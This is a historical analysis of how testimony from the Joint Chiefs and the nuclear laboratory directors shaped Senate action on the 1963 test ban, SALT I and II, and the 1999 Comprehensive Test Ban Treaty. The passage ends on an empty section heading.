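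Senator Henry Jackson of Washington was a Democrat who specialised in defence, and his support could reassure other senators. On 21 July Senator Clinton Anderson told McCone that Jackson, Russell and Stuart Symington would all support the treaty. McCone had dinner with Jackson that night and came away less sure, because Jackson would not commit himself and said that the three senators would have to meet and make up their minds. Jackson spent much of the evening attacking McNamara over the TFX, a military aircraft contract, and McCone thought that this quarrel alone might turn him against the test ban. At that stage, the administration's difficulty with Jackson had at least as much to do with McNamara as with nuclear weapons, so testimony from the chiefs was unlikely to resolve it.

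### Testing the effect on the vote

The treaty received 80 votes, 14 more than the 66 it needed with 99 senators voting. The one absentee, Clair Engle of California, sent word from hospital that he would have voted yes (reported in Real Time 1960s' *U.S. Senate Votes to Ratify Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The chiefs' endorsement was therefore decisive only if at least fifteen of the 80 senators would have voted no without it.

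Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, believe that the treaty would have failed if the chiefs had testified against it. Kennedy seems to have feared much the same in July. But McCone told the planning meeting that he did not think Congress or the public would respond particularly well to a protest from the chiefs, and he advised his colleagues to accept whatever criticism came. Both views are guesses about something that never happened. McCone's deserves some weight because he was advising people who would have to live with the consequences, and his reputation as a cold warrior makes it more credible.

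Early soundings of senators also favoured the treaty. Officials at the 21 July meeting reported that most key senators were on board, three weeks before the chiefs announced their support. This is evidence that the testimony did not have a large effect. However, some of the names came second-hand, and Senator Russell, whom Anderson had counted as a supporter, went on to oppose the treaty. A matching count from September would be needed to show how many senators the hearings moved. After the vote, Time wrote that only the size of the majority had ever been in serious doubt. It had been more cautious before the debate, when it reported that several senators who voted for the treaty in committee had reserved the right to change their minds. It also reported that the lone opponent in committee, Russell Long of Louisiana, had said he would probably vote yes if the administration satisfied certain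 doubts.

The best evidence that the safeguards influenced the vote concerns Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader. On 9 September he and Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, met Kennedy, who agreed to send the Senate a letter about the nuclear programmes that would continue under the treaty. Dirksen announced the same day that he would vote yes. Kennedy's letter, dated 10 September, gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that included the four safeguards in different words, and Dirksen read it to the Senate on the 11th. The Congressional Research Service credits these assurances with helping to win Dirksen's support and, through him, the Senate's.

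The dates fit that account, since Dirksen announced his support after Kennedy had promised the letter but before he received it. They also fit the possibility that Dirksen had already decided and wanted something to show his colleagues. He said the letter would be "extremely helpful" in calming some senators' fears that the ban might favour Russia. In either case, most of the letter's content came from the chiefs, who had told senators what would make the treaty acceptable. Dirksen got the president to promise it in public.

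Vance Hartke, an Indiana Democrat, mentioned the assurances when he explained his yes vote on 11 September. He said that many senators had serious reservations, and that Kennedy had pledged to continue underground tests and to stay ready for others. But he spoke with more feeling about radioactive fallout. He said the treaty would have been useful even if it lasted only a day or a week, because it might save infants from death and crippling. Given that belief, he would probably have voted yes without any safeguards. Hartke had spent part of the debate putting his constituents' worries to Fulbright. The president's promises gave him something to tell them, and seem to have helped him defend his vote more than they persuaded him to cast it.

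### Fallout, public opinion and the party leaders

Fallout had troubled the public since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962 alone, according to Kimball and Boese, and that October the Cuban missile crisis added a fear of war. Kennedy believed he needed strong public support to get the treaty through the Senate, so he campaigned for it, beginning with a televised address the day after the negotiators finished. He also sent senators to the signing in Moscow, partly to interest them in the treaty. By September the treaty had wide public approval, which Burr and Montford credit to years of anti-nuclear activism as well as the White House's efforts.

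Public opinion probably explains most of the Senate support for the treaty. It had been building for years before the chiefs said anything in favour, and it gave senators of both parties a reason to vote yes that was unrelated to nuclear yields. It explains less well why the treaty kept the support of hawkish senators, who worried about Soviet strength. Kennedy wrote his letter for these senators, and Dirksen's support made it easier for the Republicans among them to vote yes. In *Statement by the President Following the Senate Vote*, Kennedy (1963) thanked the leaders of both parties and pointed to the treaty's wide public support.

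The chiefs most likely did more to keep senators from opposing the treaty than to win new votes for it. If they had testified against it, Stennis and Russell would have had the support of the country's senior officers for their report, and Dirksen would have found it much harder to support a Democratic president. The treaty could plausibly have lost fifteen votes, but the 1963 record is not enough to establish this.

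### Why open dissent did not sink the treaty

Power and Teller failed to stop the treaty partly because their objections were expected. Power had often defied his superiors, and Teller had argued against test bans since the 1950s. As with the hardliner in the earlier worked example, senators could learn little from their opposition. Fulbright told the Senate that "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller," dismissing his testimony on much the same grounds.

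People of equal or higher standing also answered their objections. The chiefs had examined missile defence, the subject of Teller's main complaint, and concluded that the American system did not depend on atmospheric testing, although further tests would have given both sides a more capable defence. Power doubted that the country would keep up its nuclear effort, but senators who agreed with him could press for firm safeguards instead of voting no. If the chiefs had split evenly, or if Taylor had shared Power's view, there would have been no such authority to cite against the dissenters.

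The treaty put few limits on the weapons programme. The laboratories could keep designing warheads and testing them underground, and the services gave up no missiles or bombers. The limited ban looks like the shallow cuts that Kreps and colleagues expect from a dovish president. The chiefs had judged in June that a ban on all tests would be incompatible with national security unless it provided for inspections and exempted explosions too small to detect. But Kennedy had told Harriman to seek the most comprehensive treaty he could get. Khrushchev ruled out a complete ban on the first day of the Moscow talks by refusing all inspections, so Kennedy did not have to ask the chiefs to endorse one.

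## SALT I and SALT II: what the chiefs' support cost and what it achieved

Unlike the 1963 test ban, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, which began in November 1969, dealt directly with weapons that the armed services already had. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two resulting agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement, which Nixon sent to both houses of Congress for approval by simple majorities, froze offensive missile launchers for five years at unequal numbers. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers to the Soviet Union's 1,618, and could have up to 710 on submarines to the Soviet Union's 950. In return, the United States kept its lead in bombers and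 warheads.

### What the chiefs asked for in 1972

In November 1971 the chiefs told Defense Secretary Melvin Laird that Soviet missile construction had made a freeze militarily unsound, and they proposed instead a ceiling of 2,375 strategic weapons for each side. Poole (2013), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972*, traces their retreat from this position, partly through the diary of their chairman, Admiral Thomas Moorer. On 1 May 1972 Moorer told Nixon that the chiefs would endorse Brezhnev's latest offer only if the United States immediately accelerated Trident, its planned missile submarine. On 19 May, when national security adviser Henry Kissinger briefed hawkish members of Congress, Moorer told them that unless they funded Trident and the B-1 bomber, "we could not live with this proposed agreement."

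The next day Nixon told Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, to assure conservatives that the military "totally supports what we are doing", according to documents that Kreps and colleagues cite. The military's support was not yet total. On 25 May, with Nixon in Moscow, the Soviet side insisted on keeping some old missile submarines outside the limits, and Moorer advised delay. Haig telephoned to report the president's distress. After a conference call, the chiefs offered to "acquiesce", provided that the United States accelerated its own weapons programmes. Haig asked for more supportive wording, and the chiefs considered several options before settling on "in accord". They also dropped a request to count some of the old submarines' missiles against the Soviet total, but they kept the condition about American weapons.

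Moorer had his own job to consider. In March Kissinger had told Laird that perhaps the administration should not reappoint Moorer if he could not bring the chiefs into line. Senators who later heard Moorer testify could not have known about that remark.

On 2 June the chiefs set out their conditions as three "assurances": better intelligence on Soviet compliance, aggressive modernisation of the permitted forces, and vigorous research. These closely resemble the safeguards of 1963, but this time the chiefs also named particular weapons. They wanted Trident, the B-1 and the defence of missile fields to continue at full pace, and they wanted a missile defence for Washington. Moorer repeated this position to the Foreign Relations Committee. Laird was blunter, telling reporters on 6 June that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused to fund the Trident submarine and other offensive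 weapons.

### Whether Nixon paid anything

Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the administration had been "determined to do anyway" what the chiefs demanded. He had some reason to play down the concession, but Kreps and colleagues found that Nixon had requested extra money for Trident before the negotiators finished. A taped conversation from that June, published by the State Department as *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President’s Assistant*, also supports Kissinger. William Rogers, the secretary of state, asks how he should testify now that Laird has tied ratification to the weapons. Nixon says the administration should favour both weapons, "but I wouldn't link it." He feared a fight with senators like William Fulbright, the Foreign Relations chairman. Rogers feared that Senator Henry Jackson, the defence specialist who had supported the test ban,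 might hold up ratification until he had seen the defence budget.

If Nixon would have requested the weapons anyway, he gave up nothing by promising them. The chiefs still had something to gain, because Congress would decide whether to fund them. Nixon reminded Republican leaders that the ABM programme had once survived by a single vote, and he saw no chance of a crash increase in the defence budget. By making their support conditional, the chiefs put pressure on senators who wanted the treaty and disliked the B-1. In that sense, Laird and Moorer were asking the treaty's liberal supporters to make a concession by voting for weapons they disliked. Moorer's recollection in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Moorer, 1986* (1986) that one of his two main worries about the ABM Treaty was whether the United States would build what it was allowed to build fits this reading.

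Nixon did make a concession in the treaty itself to win the chiefs' support. On the June tape, Kissinger calls the right to defend Washington "one major mistake". He says the administration asked for it because Laird and the chiefs pressed for it and Laird had guaranteed in writing that Congress would fund it. Kissinger thought the United States could otherwise have kept a second missile field, Malmstrom in Montana, as its other defended site. But Poole reports that the chiefs had wanted three sites and recommended Washington only after the choice had narrowed to two.

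The chiefs got less than they had asked for, and much of it came late:

| What the chiefs wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Trident as soon as possible | The first one became operational in 1981 |
| The B-1 bomber | President Carter cancelled it; the first one became operational in 1986 |
| Missile defence of Washington | Congress never funded it |
| Missile defence of land-based missile fields | Congress paid to finish one site, in North Dakota, which closed in 1975 |
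| Equal numbers of weapons on both sides | Absent from the 1972 agreements; Congress called for it in any later treaty |

### How senators used the testimony in 1972

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August by 88 votes to 2. According to Kreps and colleagues, the administration was hearing as early as January that no more than twenty senators would oppose an agreement, fewer than the 34 needed to block it. The treaty would therefore probably have won two thirds without Moorer's testimony, although the people making those early estimates may have assumed that the chiefs would support the agreement. Nixon wanted an overwhelming vote, and the testimony may have helped shrink the opposition from twenty to two. Brezhnev's concessions in April and the popularity of the Moscow summit could have done the same.

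Both sides used what the chiefs had said. William Van Cleave, a former Pentagon adviser to the SALT delegation, opposed the agreements before the Armed Services Committee on 25 July. In *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, Van Cleave (1972) treats the conditions set by Laird and the chiefs as an admission that the agreements were unsatisfactory on their own. He expected the Senate to approve them anyway, so he asked senators to vote "Yes, but…" and to act on their reservations through the defence budget. John Stennis, the committee's chairman, missed most of this because he had to manage that year's weapons bill on the Senate floor.

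In the debate on 3 August, Senator Hubert Humphrey argued that the United States already had enough, using an assessment the chiefs had offered as a reason to build more. He compared Moorer's testimony with a more optimistic published estimate and said that even on Moorer's figures, the two arsenals would be almost identical in strength over the next five years (Congressional Record, 1972).

The chiefs' demand for equal numbers had a clearer effect. Jackson proposed that any future treaty should give both sides equal numbers of weapons, and the Senate agreed by 56 votes to 35. The chiefs had been asking for this since November, and Moorer had explained it at the briefing on 19 May, which Jackson attended. Jackson was hawkish enough to have reached the idea alone, but he could present it as the view of the country's senior officers. The White House backed the amendment to keep his support.

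### SALT II and the chiefs' conditional yes

Carter and Brezhnev signed the second treaty, SALT II, in June 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. That autumn senators argued over a Soviet brigade in Cuba and then watched the hostage crisis in Iran. Carter gave up on ratification when Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in late December. Because there was no vote, nobody can count the senators whom the chiefs' support won over, or say whether they would have been enough. The record shows what senators asked for after the chiefs had testified and how far Carter moved to meet them, but not whether those senators would have voted yes if they got what they wanted.

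General David Jones, by then chairman, gave the chiefs' verdict to the Foreign Relations Committee in July. *SALT II and U.S. Strategic Safeguards* (Jones 1979), an article adapted from that testimony, calls the treaty a modest but useful step in a long process. The treaty required the Soviet Union to give up more than 250 older weapons systems and limited its largest missile to ten warheads. Jones disliked that the Soviet Union kept its very large missiles, which the treaty denied to the United States, and that its Backfire bomber did not count towards the overall limit. He said none of the chiefs was "totally at ease" with all the provisions.

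The chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the country improve its monitoring and carry out a series of modernisation programmes, including the MX, a mobile missile with ten warheads that the administration had just decided to develop. Jones said that without that commitment the treaty would make little difference and might even be "a net loss". He most feared that it might become a "tranquilizer" for the American people, much as his predecessors had worried about euphoria in 1963.

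Jones also complained that the chiefs had endorsed SALT I in 1972 on the assurance that certain programmes would follow, and that the country had not heeded their advice. His complaint was partly fair, because Congress and two presidents had delivered little by 1979. It also gave wary senators a reason to discount any new promise Carter made to the chiefs and to insist on seeing the money first.

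An anonymous Pentagon official quoted by Kreps and colleagues wrote that the chiefs' support was "part of a silent bargaining process with the Administration". One unnamed source is weak evidence, but other records support this account. The official *History of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* volume on the Carter years describes the chiefs as increasingly uneasy about a new agreement without firm commitments to strengthen American forces. In November 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, sent the president a memorandum about a meeting with the chiefs on SALT and force modernisation, so the two subjects were already on the same agenda. Carter had taken office hoping to cut defence spending and had cancelled the B-1, so new weapons were a real concession for him, as they had not been for Nixon. Senators heard the chiefs' conditions in public but could not know what Carter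 had offered in private or how much less the chiefs would have accepted.

### The general who resigned

Lieutenant General Edward Rowny had represented the chiefs at the talks since 1973 and was also their principal adviser on arms control. Nixon had let Jackson choose him, an unusual privilege according to the official history of the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Carter's administration kept him in the post to placate Jackson. By his own account, Rowny warned the chiefs in December 1977 that the emerging treaty would not be in the national interest, and they agreed but told him to keep trying to improve it.

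In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny says that he asked to retire on the last night of the talks. By his account, the Soviet side reopened the text on the evening of 14 June 1979 and won further concessions, and the negotiators initialed it just after midnight. He then cabled the chairman that he could not support the treaty and wanted to retire. However, NZPA-Reuter's *General quits over S.A.L.T*, published the same week, cites Pentagon sources who said that he had asked to retire the month before and had explained his reservations in a letter. The earlier date is more likely, because the report is contemporary and Rowny was speaking years later. If so, he decided to leave before the concessions of the last night.

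Rowny retired at the end of June to speak against the treaty, according to his obituary in The New York Times (2017). He describes himself as one of the opponents' "star witnesses" in the Senate. He was valuable to them because he had represented the chiefs through six years of negotiations and could dispute their testimony from inside knowledge. He says that the chiefs gave in to heavy pressure from the White House, and that only the commandant of the Marine Corps agreed with him to the end. Jones's article, which presents the position of the Joint Chiefs as a body, mentions no dissent. Rowny's memory of the Senate proceedings is also unreliable. He places the start of the hearings after the August recess, but Jones had already testified in July.

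Rowny probably did not change many votes. Jackson, his patron, likened the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and did not need persuading. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, announced his opposition on 27 June, while Rowny was still in uniform. White House staff had predicted in May that Baker, who wanted to be president, would demand a "huge and well-publicized price" for his support. Senators who knew how Rowny had got his job could also have predicted that he would oppose the treaty. His resignation probably did more to protect existing opponents from the charge that they were ignoring the military than to create new ones. Carter had kept Rowny as a concession to Jackson, but this backfired because it gave Jackson an expert witness without winning his support.

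### Senator Nunn's price

Even before the treaty was finished, the White House expected to need more than the chiefs' support. Two days after the 1978 elections, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, estimated that the administration had to win 20 of 24 undecided senators. After losing Jackson and Baker, it concentrated on Sam Nunn, a conservative Georgia Democrat with a reputation for military expertise. Lawton Chiles of Florida told a reporter that SALT was so complicated that most senators "look around for somebody you can trust". Nunn knew far less about the weapons than the chiefs did, but unlike them he did not work for the president. Brzezinski and the White House's chief lobbyist had told Carter in January that Nunn might be one of the few senators who could effectively counter Jackson.

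When the hearings opened in July, Nunn said he would support the treaty in return for a substantially larger defence budget. In a letter to Carter on 2 August, he and two colleagues asked for increases of at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter had requested 3 percent. Kreps and colleagues note that Nunn was asking for more than the chiefs had wanted, and that Carter was unhappy at the prospect of spending more than the Pentagon had requested.

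The chiefs' testimony may have helped Nunn to make his case. Jones had just told the Senate that the treaty might do harm unless the country spent more on its strategic forces, but he had named programmes without giving a total, so Nunn could accept the chiefs' reasoning and set the total himself. Nunn was less interested in strategic weapons than in the whole defence programme, which he thought Carter had neglected, so a promise about the MX alone would not have satisfied him. Senators already expected the chiefs to endorse the treaty by the time they did. The endorsement kept ratification possible, but it gave Nunn no reason to lower his demand.

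Carter at first refused in public, then conceded part of the increase in early October, and on 12 December announced a rise of about 4 percent. Nunn was still not fully satisfied, and five days later he and eighteen other senators wrote to Carter about the country's slipping military position. Even so, Nunn seems to have been leaning towards supporting the treaty, since he had voted against releasing an Armed Services Committee report, written by Jackson, that condemned it. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, believes that the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in mid to late August, before Carter had offered Nunn anything. If he is right, Carter conceded the larger budget because the vote was delayed, and the delay had little to do with the chiefs.

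Carter could not simply have met the full demand in July. In March, three senators who favoured arms control, George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire, had written to warn him against building up weapons that the treaty left unrestricted. Each increase that might win over Nunn and the senators who followed him risked losing others who wanted the treaty because they hoped to spend less on arms.

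## The 1999 test ban vote: what the laboratory directors' doubts did

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Approval required 66 of the 99 votes. Six days earlier, the directors of the three weapons laboratories had told the Armed Services Committee that they expected to keep American warheads working without nuclear tests but could not be certain of it. Opponents cited these doubts throughout the floor debate, but the testimony probably did not decide the outcome, because enough senators to block the treaty had apparently made up their minds weeks before the hearing. The directors' doubts may have mattered more in 1997, when two of the directors put them in writing.

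### Keeping old warheads without testing them

President Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996. It extends the 1963 ban to underground tests but does not limit the number of weapons, so the main technical question for the Senate was whether the existing ones would keep working.

Warheads deteriorate with age, partly because plutonium gives off heat that slowly degrades organic materials such as the high explosive around it. Tritium, a radioactive gas required for the warhead to work properly, decays by about 5.5% a year, so the laboratories must keep replacing it. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense and of energy, told a Senate subcommittee in October 1997 that the United States had expected its warheads to last about 20 years and had kept replacing them with newly tested designs before they grew old. Under a test ban it would have to keep the old warheads and renew their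 parts. Some new parts could not be identical to the originals because manufacturers had closed or environmental rules had banned the chemicals used to make them. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997) contains his testimony and the two directors' letters.

In stockpile stewardship, the laboratories take warheads apart to look for cracks, corrosion and other changes, then estimate how a defect would affect the explosion, partly using data from about 1,000 past tests. This work was under way in 1999, but much of the best equipment did not exist yet. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser meant to produce small fusion reactions, was late and over budget, and nobody would know whether it worked as intended until it ran. Computers also could not yet simulate an unevenly damaged warhead in three dimensions. The directors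 therefore had to predict whether unfinished tools would solve problems that had not yet appeared.

Schlesinger thought the government had asked the laboratories the wrong question. If it had asked how to be as confident as possible in the warheads, they would, in his view, have recommended periodic tests. Instead it asked how best to sustain confidence after testing ended, and they designed a vigorous programme to do that. He had a point, since the directors answered the two questions differently. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos until 1997, wrote that testing remained the most effective way to ensure that the weapons were safe and reliable, but that it was his duty to manage without it once the president had decided. Senators for and against the treaty could therefore both quote the directors accurately.

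### The 1997 letters to Senator Kyl

Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who became one of the treaty's leading opponents, sent the laboratories 21 questions in 1997. Hecker replied on 24 September, the day after Clinton submitted the treaty to the Senate, and Bruce Tarter of Livermore replied five days later.

Kyl first asked whether confidence in the warheads would decline without testing. Hecker wrote that it had already "decreased somewhat" in the five years since the last test, and that this was inevitable, but that he had found the decline manageable so far. Tarter avoided a direct yes or no. He still had confidence in the stockpile and believed stewardship would let him keep certifying it, but he warned that confidence would fall to "an unacceptable level" without either a successful stewardship programme or extensive testing.

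Both directors gave examples of problems that a nuclear test would once have settled. Hecker mentioned several since 1992 that would have called for an explosion in the kiloton range. His laboratory had instead dealt with them through calculations, experiments and a review by Livermore. Tarter wrote that he would have tested the W87 missile warhead after a structural change if testing had been allowed, but that he expected to certify it without a test. Neither director thought that any current problem required a test.

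Hecker also wrote that the laboratories "could not guarantee the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile indefinitely without testing." Kyl could use this admission without the argument that followed it. Hecker did not conclude that the country should resume testing. He thought that replacing a fully funded stewardship programme with an occasional test would leave the country less sure of its weapons in the long run, because a test mainly exposes existing problems, while a better understanding of the physics might predict new ones.

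Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the 1997 hearing, read out remarks that senior laboratory and Energy Department officials had made to his staff. One had said of the stewardship programme, "We hope it is good enough." According to Cochran, nearly all of them would have preferred to delay joining the treaty until the programme was more mature. These remarks are weaker evidence than the signed letters, because Cochran did not name the officials and his staff had chosen what to quote. Still, they suggest that people inside the laboratories were at least as cautious as their directors.

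### Safeguard F

Clinton had tried to deal with this uncertainty in advance. On 11 August 1995 he set six conditions for joining a test ban, much as Kennedy had promised the chiefs' safeguards in 1963. The last of them, Safeguard F, covered the possibility that stewardship might fail. It would work as follows:

1. The laboratory directors, the head of Strategic Command and the Nuclear Weapons Council advise the secretaries of defense and energy on the condition of the warheads.
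2. The secretaries inform the president if they can no longer certify, with a high level of confidence, the safety or reliability of a warhead type that they consider critical to deterrence.
3. The president, in consultation with Congress, "would be prepared to withdraw" from the treaty and carry out whatever tests were necessary. The treaty allows a country to leave if its supreme national interests require it.

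This made the directors' task easier, because they only had to promise to speak up if they lost confidence in the warheads, not that the warheads would work for decades. Tarter called the right to withdraw a matter of "utmost importance", and Hecker cited Safeguard F as one reason he was reasonably confident in the programme.

Robert Barker, a former weapons designer who was then an assistant to Tarter, doubted that Safeguard F would ever lead to a test. He told the 1997 hearing that its wording committed the president only to consider one, after a complicated process involving many officials. He added that the world would know the United States had found a serious fault in its arsenal, and he was troubled by the public debate that would follow. Barker was not neutral, since he recommended resuming tests and saw no benefit in the treaty. But he was right that nothing in Safeguard F required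 a future president to act.

Tarter estimated that the Nevada test site would need two to three years to get ready for a test, so even a president willing to test would have had to wait. He therefore wanted two kinds of warhead for every delivery system, so that if one kind failed, the other could replace it.

### Rival lists of officials

By the autumn of 1999 each side had a long list of distinguished supporters. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000) lists the people and groups in favour, starting with General Hugh Shelton, the serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and four former chairmen: John Shalikashvili, Colin Powell, William Crowe and David Jones. It also includes General Eugene Habiger, who had recently led Strategic Command and had taken part in certifying the warheads. Senator Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat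 on the committee, added 32 winners of the Nobel Prize in physics.

The opponents' most effective document was a letter from six former secretaries of defense: Schlesinger, Dick Cheney, Frank Carlucci, Caspar Weinberger, Donald Rumsfeld and Melvin Laird. They argued that without testing, confidence in the weapons "would inevitably decline", which would weaken deterrence. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, said that four former directors of central intelligence and two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, Thomas Moorer and John Vessey, also opposed the treaty. Moorer and Jones, who had each given the Senate the chiefs' conditional support for a SALT agreement, took opposite sides on the test ban.

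Former laboratory directors were divided too. The committee printed a statement from some who opposed the treaty. John Nuckolls, a former Livermore director, wrote to Kyl in September that remanufactured parts might copy existing defects and introduce new ones. Herbert York, Livermore's founding director, supported the treaty.

The many prominent people on both sides probably changed few minds. All six former defense secretaries had served Republican presidents, and senators would have expected most of them to oppose a Democratic president's test ban. Powell's support should have carried more weight by the reasoning of Kreps and colleagues, because he had been chairman under the first President Bush. William Cohen, the serving secretary of defense, was a Republican who supported the treaty, but Kyl reminded the Senate that Cohen, as a senator, had said that halting tests would condemn Americans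 to live with unsafe nuclear weapons.

The supporters' list also named all three serving laboratory directors, which overstated their support for the treaty. In their letters, Hecker and Tarter had supported the stewardship programme but left the decision on the treaty to the politicians. The testimony on 7 October would have surprised any senator who had relied on the list.

### The hearing on 7 October

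The directors appeared before the Armed Services Committee with Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, who said that the programme was "working now", but they were more guarded. Ellis (1999) reported in *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* that John Browne, Hecker's successor at Los Alamos, called the task "an unprecedented technical challenge" and said that under a test ban reliability "cannot be taken for granted". But Browne was confident that a "fully supported and sustained program" would succeed. Tarter compared stewardship to an annual medical examination, which the warheads had passed three years running.

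Paul Robinson of Sandia had the most objections. If senators chose to ratify, he wanted them to make the safeguards more formal "to be sure they survive". He also criticised the ban on even the smallest explosions as "an unverifiable zero". Other countries might believe the treaty allowed tiny tests, while the United States would carry out none. Here he was criticising the treaty's terms, not judging American warheads.

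John Warner, the committee's chairman, then asked when the new tools would be good enough. Later Carl Levin, its senior Democrat, asked whether the directors would accept stewardship as a substitute for tests if they could rely on the safeguards. Warner and Biden read the answers into the Congressional Record (1999) the following day:

| Director | When the tools would be ready | Whether stewardship could replace tests |
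|---|---|---|
| Browne, Los Alamos | Between 2005 and 2010 | With sustained resources, "the answer is yes, and if safeguard F is there, yes" |
| Tarter, Livermore | Agreed with Browne | "Yes", if he could rely on Safeguard F |
| Robinson, Sandia | In 10 to 20 years | "I will accept it as a substitute" |

The dates probably did the treaty more harm than the directors' general caution did. Warner used them to argue that the country would go at least eight to ten years with neither tests nor a finished replacement for them. Biden replied, correctly, that stewardship was not starting from nothing and was already solving problems, but his point took longer to explain than Warner's.

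All three directors gave Levin a conditional endorsement of stewardship, but they did not endorse the treaty. Tarter made the distinction when he told senators, "It is your job, about the treaty." Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the one Democrat who had not openly supported ratification, thought the directors seemed uneasy with their answers. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, said that they had given their support only after a good deal of pressing. He also noted that they worked for the president and had testified alongside the energy secretary. By his reasoning, their support was less credible than their doubts because it was what their employer wanted to hear.

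### The missing guarantee

The New York Times reported the hearing under the headline "Experts Say Test Ban Could Impair Nuclear Arms Safety". That day, 8 October, the three directors issued a joint statement through the Energy Department. Biden guessed that they were responding to the article. They wrote that "there can never be a guarantee" that the stockpile would stay safe and reliable indefinitely without testing. But they were confident that a fully supported stewardship programme would let them maintain the deterrent, and they pointed to Safeguard F as a fallback if they were wrong.

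The statement added little beyond the signatures of Tarter and Robinson. Its main sentence repeated, almost word for word, what Browne had told the committee the day before, and the statement also repeated the admission that opponents found most useful. Kyl had already observed in his opening speech, printed in the Congressional Record (1999), that laboratory officials were careful never to guarantee that stewardship would succeed. He concluded that the deterrent was "too important to put all our eggs in the stewardship basket."

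This argument had a serious weakness, because testing had never provided a guarantee either. Schlesinger conceded in 1997 that there had never been an adequate statistical basis for measuring a weapon's reliability, and that experts had always relied partly on educated guesswork. Kyl himself quoted a 1987 Livermore report to Congress stating that no nuclear weapon was ever thoroughly tested. An honest director would refuse to guarantee the warheads whether stewardship was going well or badly, so senators could learn almost nothing about the programme from the refusal. They could have learned more from the timetable, or from Hecker's remark that confidence had already fallen a little.

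Warner nevertheless asked whether the Senate should go ahead with such a treaty unless the evidence for it was "overwhelming, and beyond a reasonable doubt". The directors could have satisfied a senator who wanted to be 80% sure, but they could not honestly offer the near certainty that Warner's standard required.

Senators also disagreed about what past tests had achieved. Kyl cited the Livermore report's finding that about a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three quarters of those cases, only testing had revealed the problem. Daryl Kimball, who campaigned for the treaty, answered with a later study in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*. The study found that tests had discovered fewer than 1% of some 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993, and that only one of the 387 tests since 1970 had detected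 a fault caused by age. Both sets of figures can be right. Livermore counted the designs that had at least one serious flaw, while the later study counted every defect, most of which technicians found by taking warheads apart. Kimball's figures are more relevant to ageing, and Livermore's to whether a newly introduced design works.

### Who was still undecided

Kyl said afterwards that by 14 September, more than three weeks before the directors testified, 34 senators had been persuaded to vote no. If he was right, at most 17 of the 51 senators who voted against the treaty were still open to persuasion. If all 17 had voted for it, the treaty would have received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed.

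Kyl's count deserves some caution because it reached the public after the vote, through an article in the conservative magazine National Review, and he had reason to present the victory as well planned. Some of the 34 may also have been less firm than he believed. But the count fits Republican leader Trent Lott's sudden offer of a vote at the end of September. Democrats, who did not know that Kyl had been quietly lobbying uncommitted Republicans with Schlesinger's help, negotiated for a little more time and accepted.

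The Arms Control Association names Warner, Pete Domenici, Richard Lugar and Chuck Hagel as the most important undeclared Republicans. All four had announced by the end of 8 October that they would vote no. The hearing may well have influenced Warner, who had chaired it and spoke at length about the directors' timetable. Domenici, who remarked after the vote that "treaties never die", represented New Mexico, home to two of the three laboratories. Lugar objected mainly to the treaty itself. He thought its verification and enforcement weak and worried about keeping the arsenal safe and reliable under an unproven stewardship programme, a concern that the directors' caution may have strengthened. He also regretted the rushed schedule, saying that "many senators know little about this treaty", and Hagel felt "trapped in a political swamp".

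Many of their colleagues seem to have agreed that the Senate was moving too fast. On 12 October, 62 senators asked their leaders to put the vote off until the next Congress. Only 48 voted for the treaty the next day, so at least 14 of the 62 wanted a delay but did not vote yes. A delay required unanimous consent, and five Republicans, including Kyl and Helms, were ready to block it. One of them, Bob Smith of New Hampshire, objected that postponement would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty. Helms had offered to drop the vote if Clinton asked the Senate in writing to set the treaty aside for the rest of his presidency, but Clinton refused. Some opponents clearly wanted to defeat the president as well as the treaty, and more confident testimony would not have changed that.

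The hurry also prevented the directors' conditional support from working as the chiefs' had in 1963, when Dirksen had time to obtain a letter from Kennedy that turned the chiefs' conditions into public promises. In 1999, according to the Arms Control Association, senators and the administration never negotiated over the six safeguards or any other conditions that might have won over sceptics. The resolution of ratification that the clerk read out on 8 October, the day after Robinson asked for firmer safeguards, listed the treaty and its annexes but contained no conditions.

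The October testimony therefore probably made the defeat larger without causing it. An earlier effect is harder to rule out. Kyl had held the directors' written admissions for two years by the time he and Schlesinger approached undecided Republicans, and he quoted Hecker's letter on the floor. Nobody has published an account of what the two men told those senators in private. If they relied on the letters, the directors did lose the treaty some votes, but through answers they gave to technical questions in 1997.

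### Budgets and honest uncertainty

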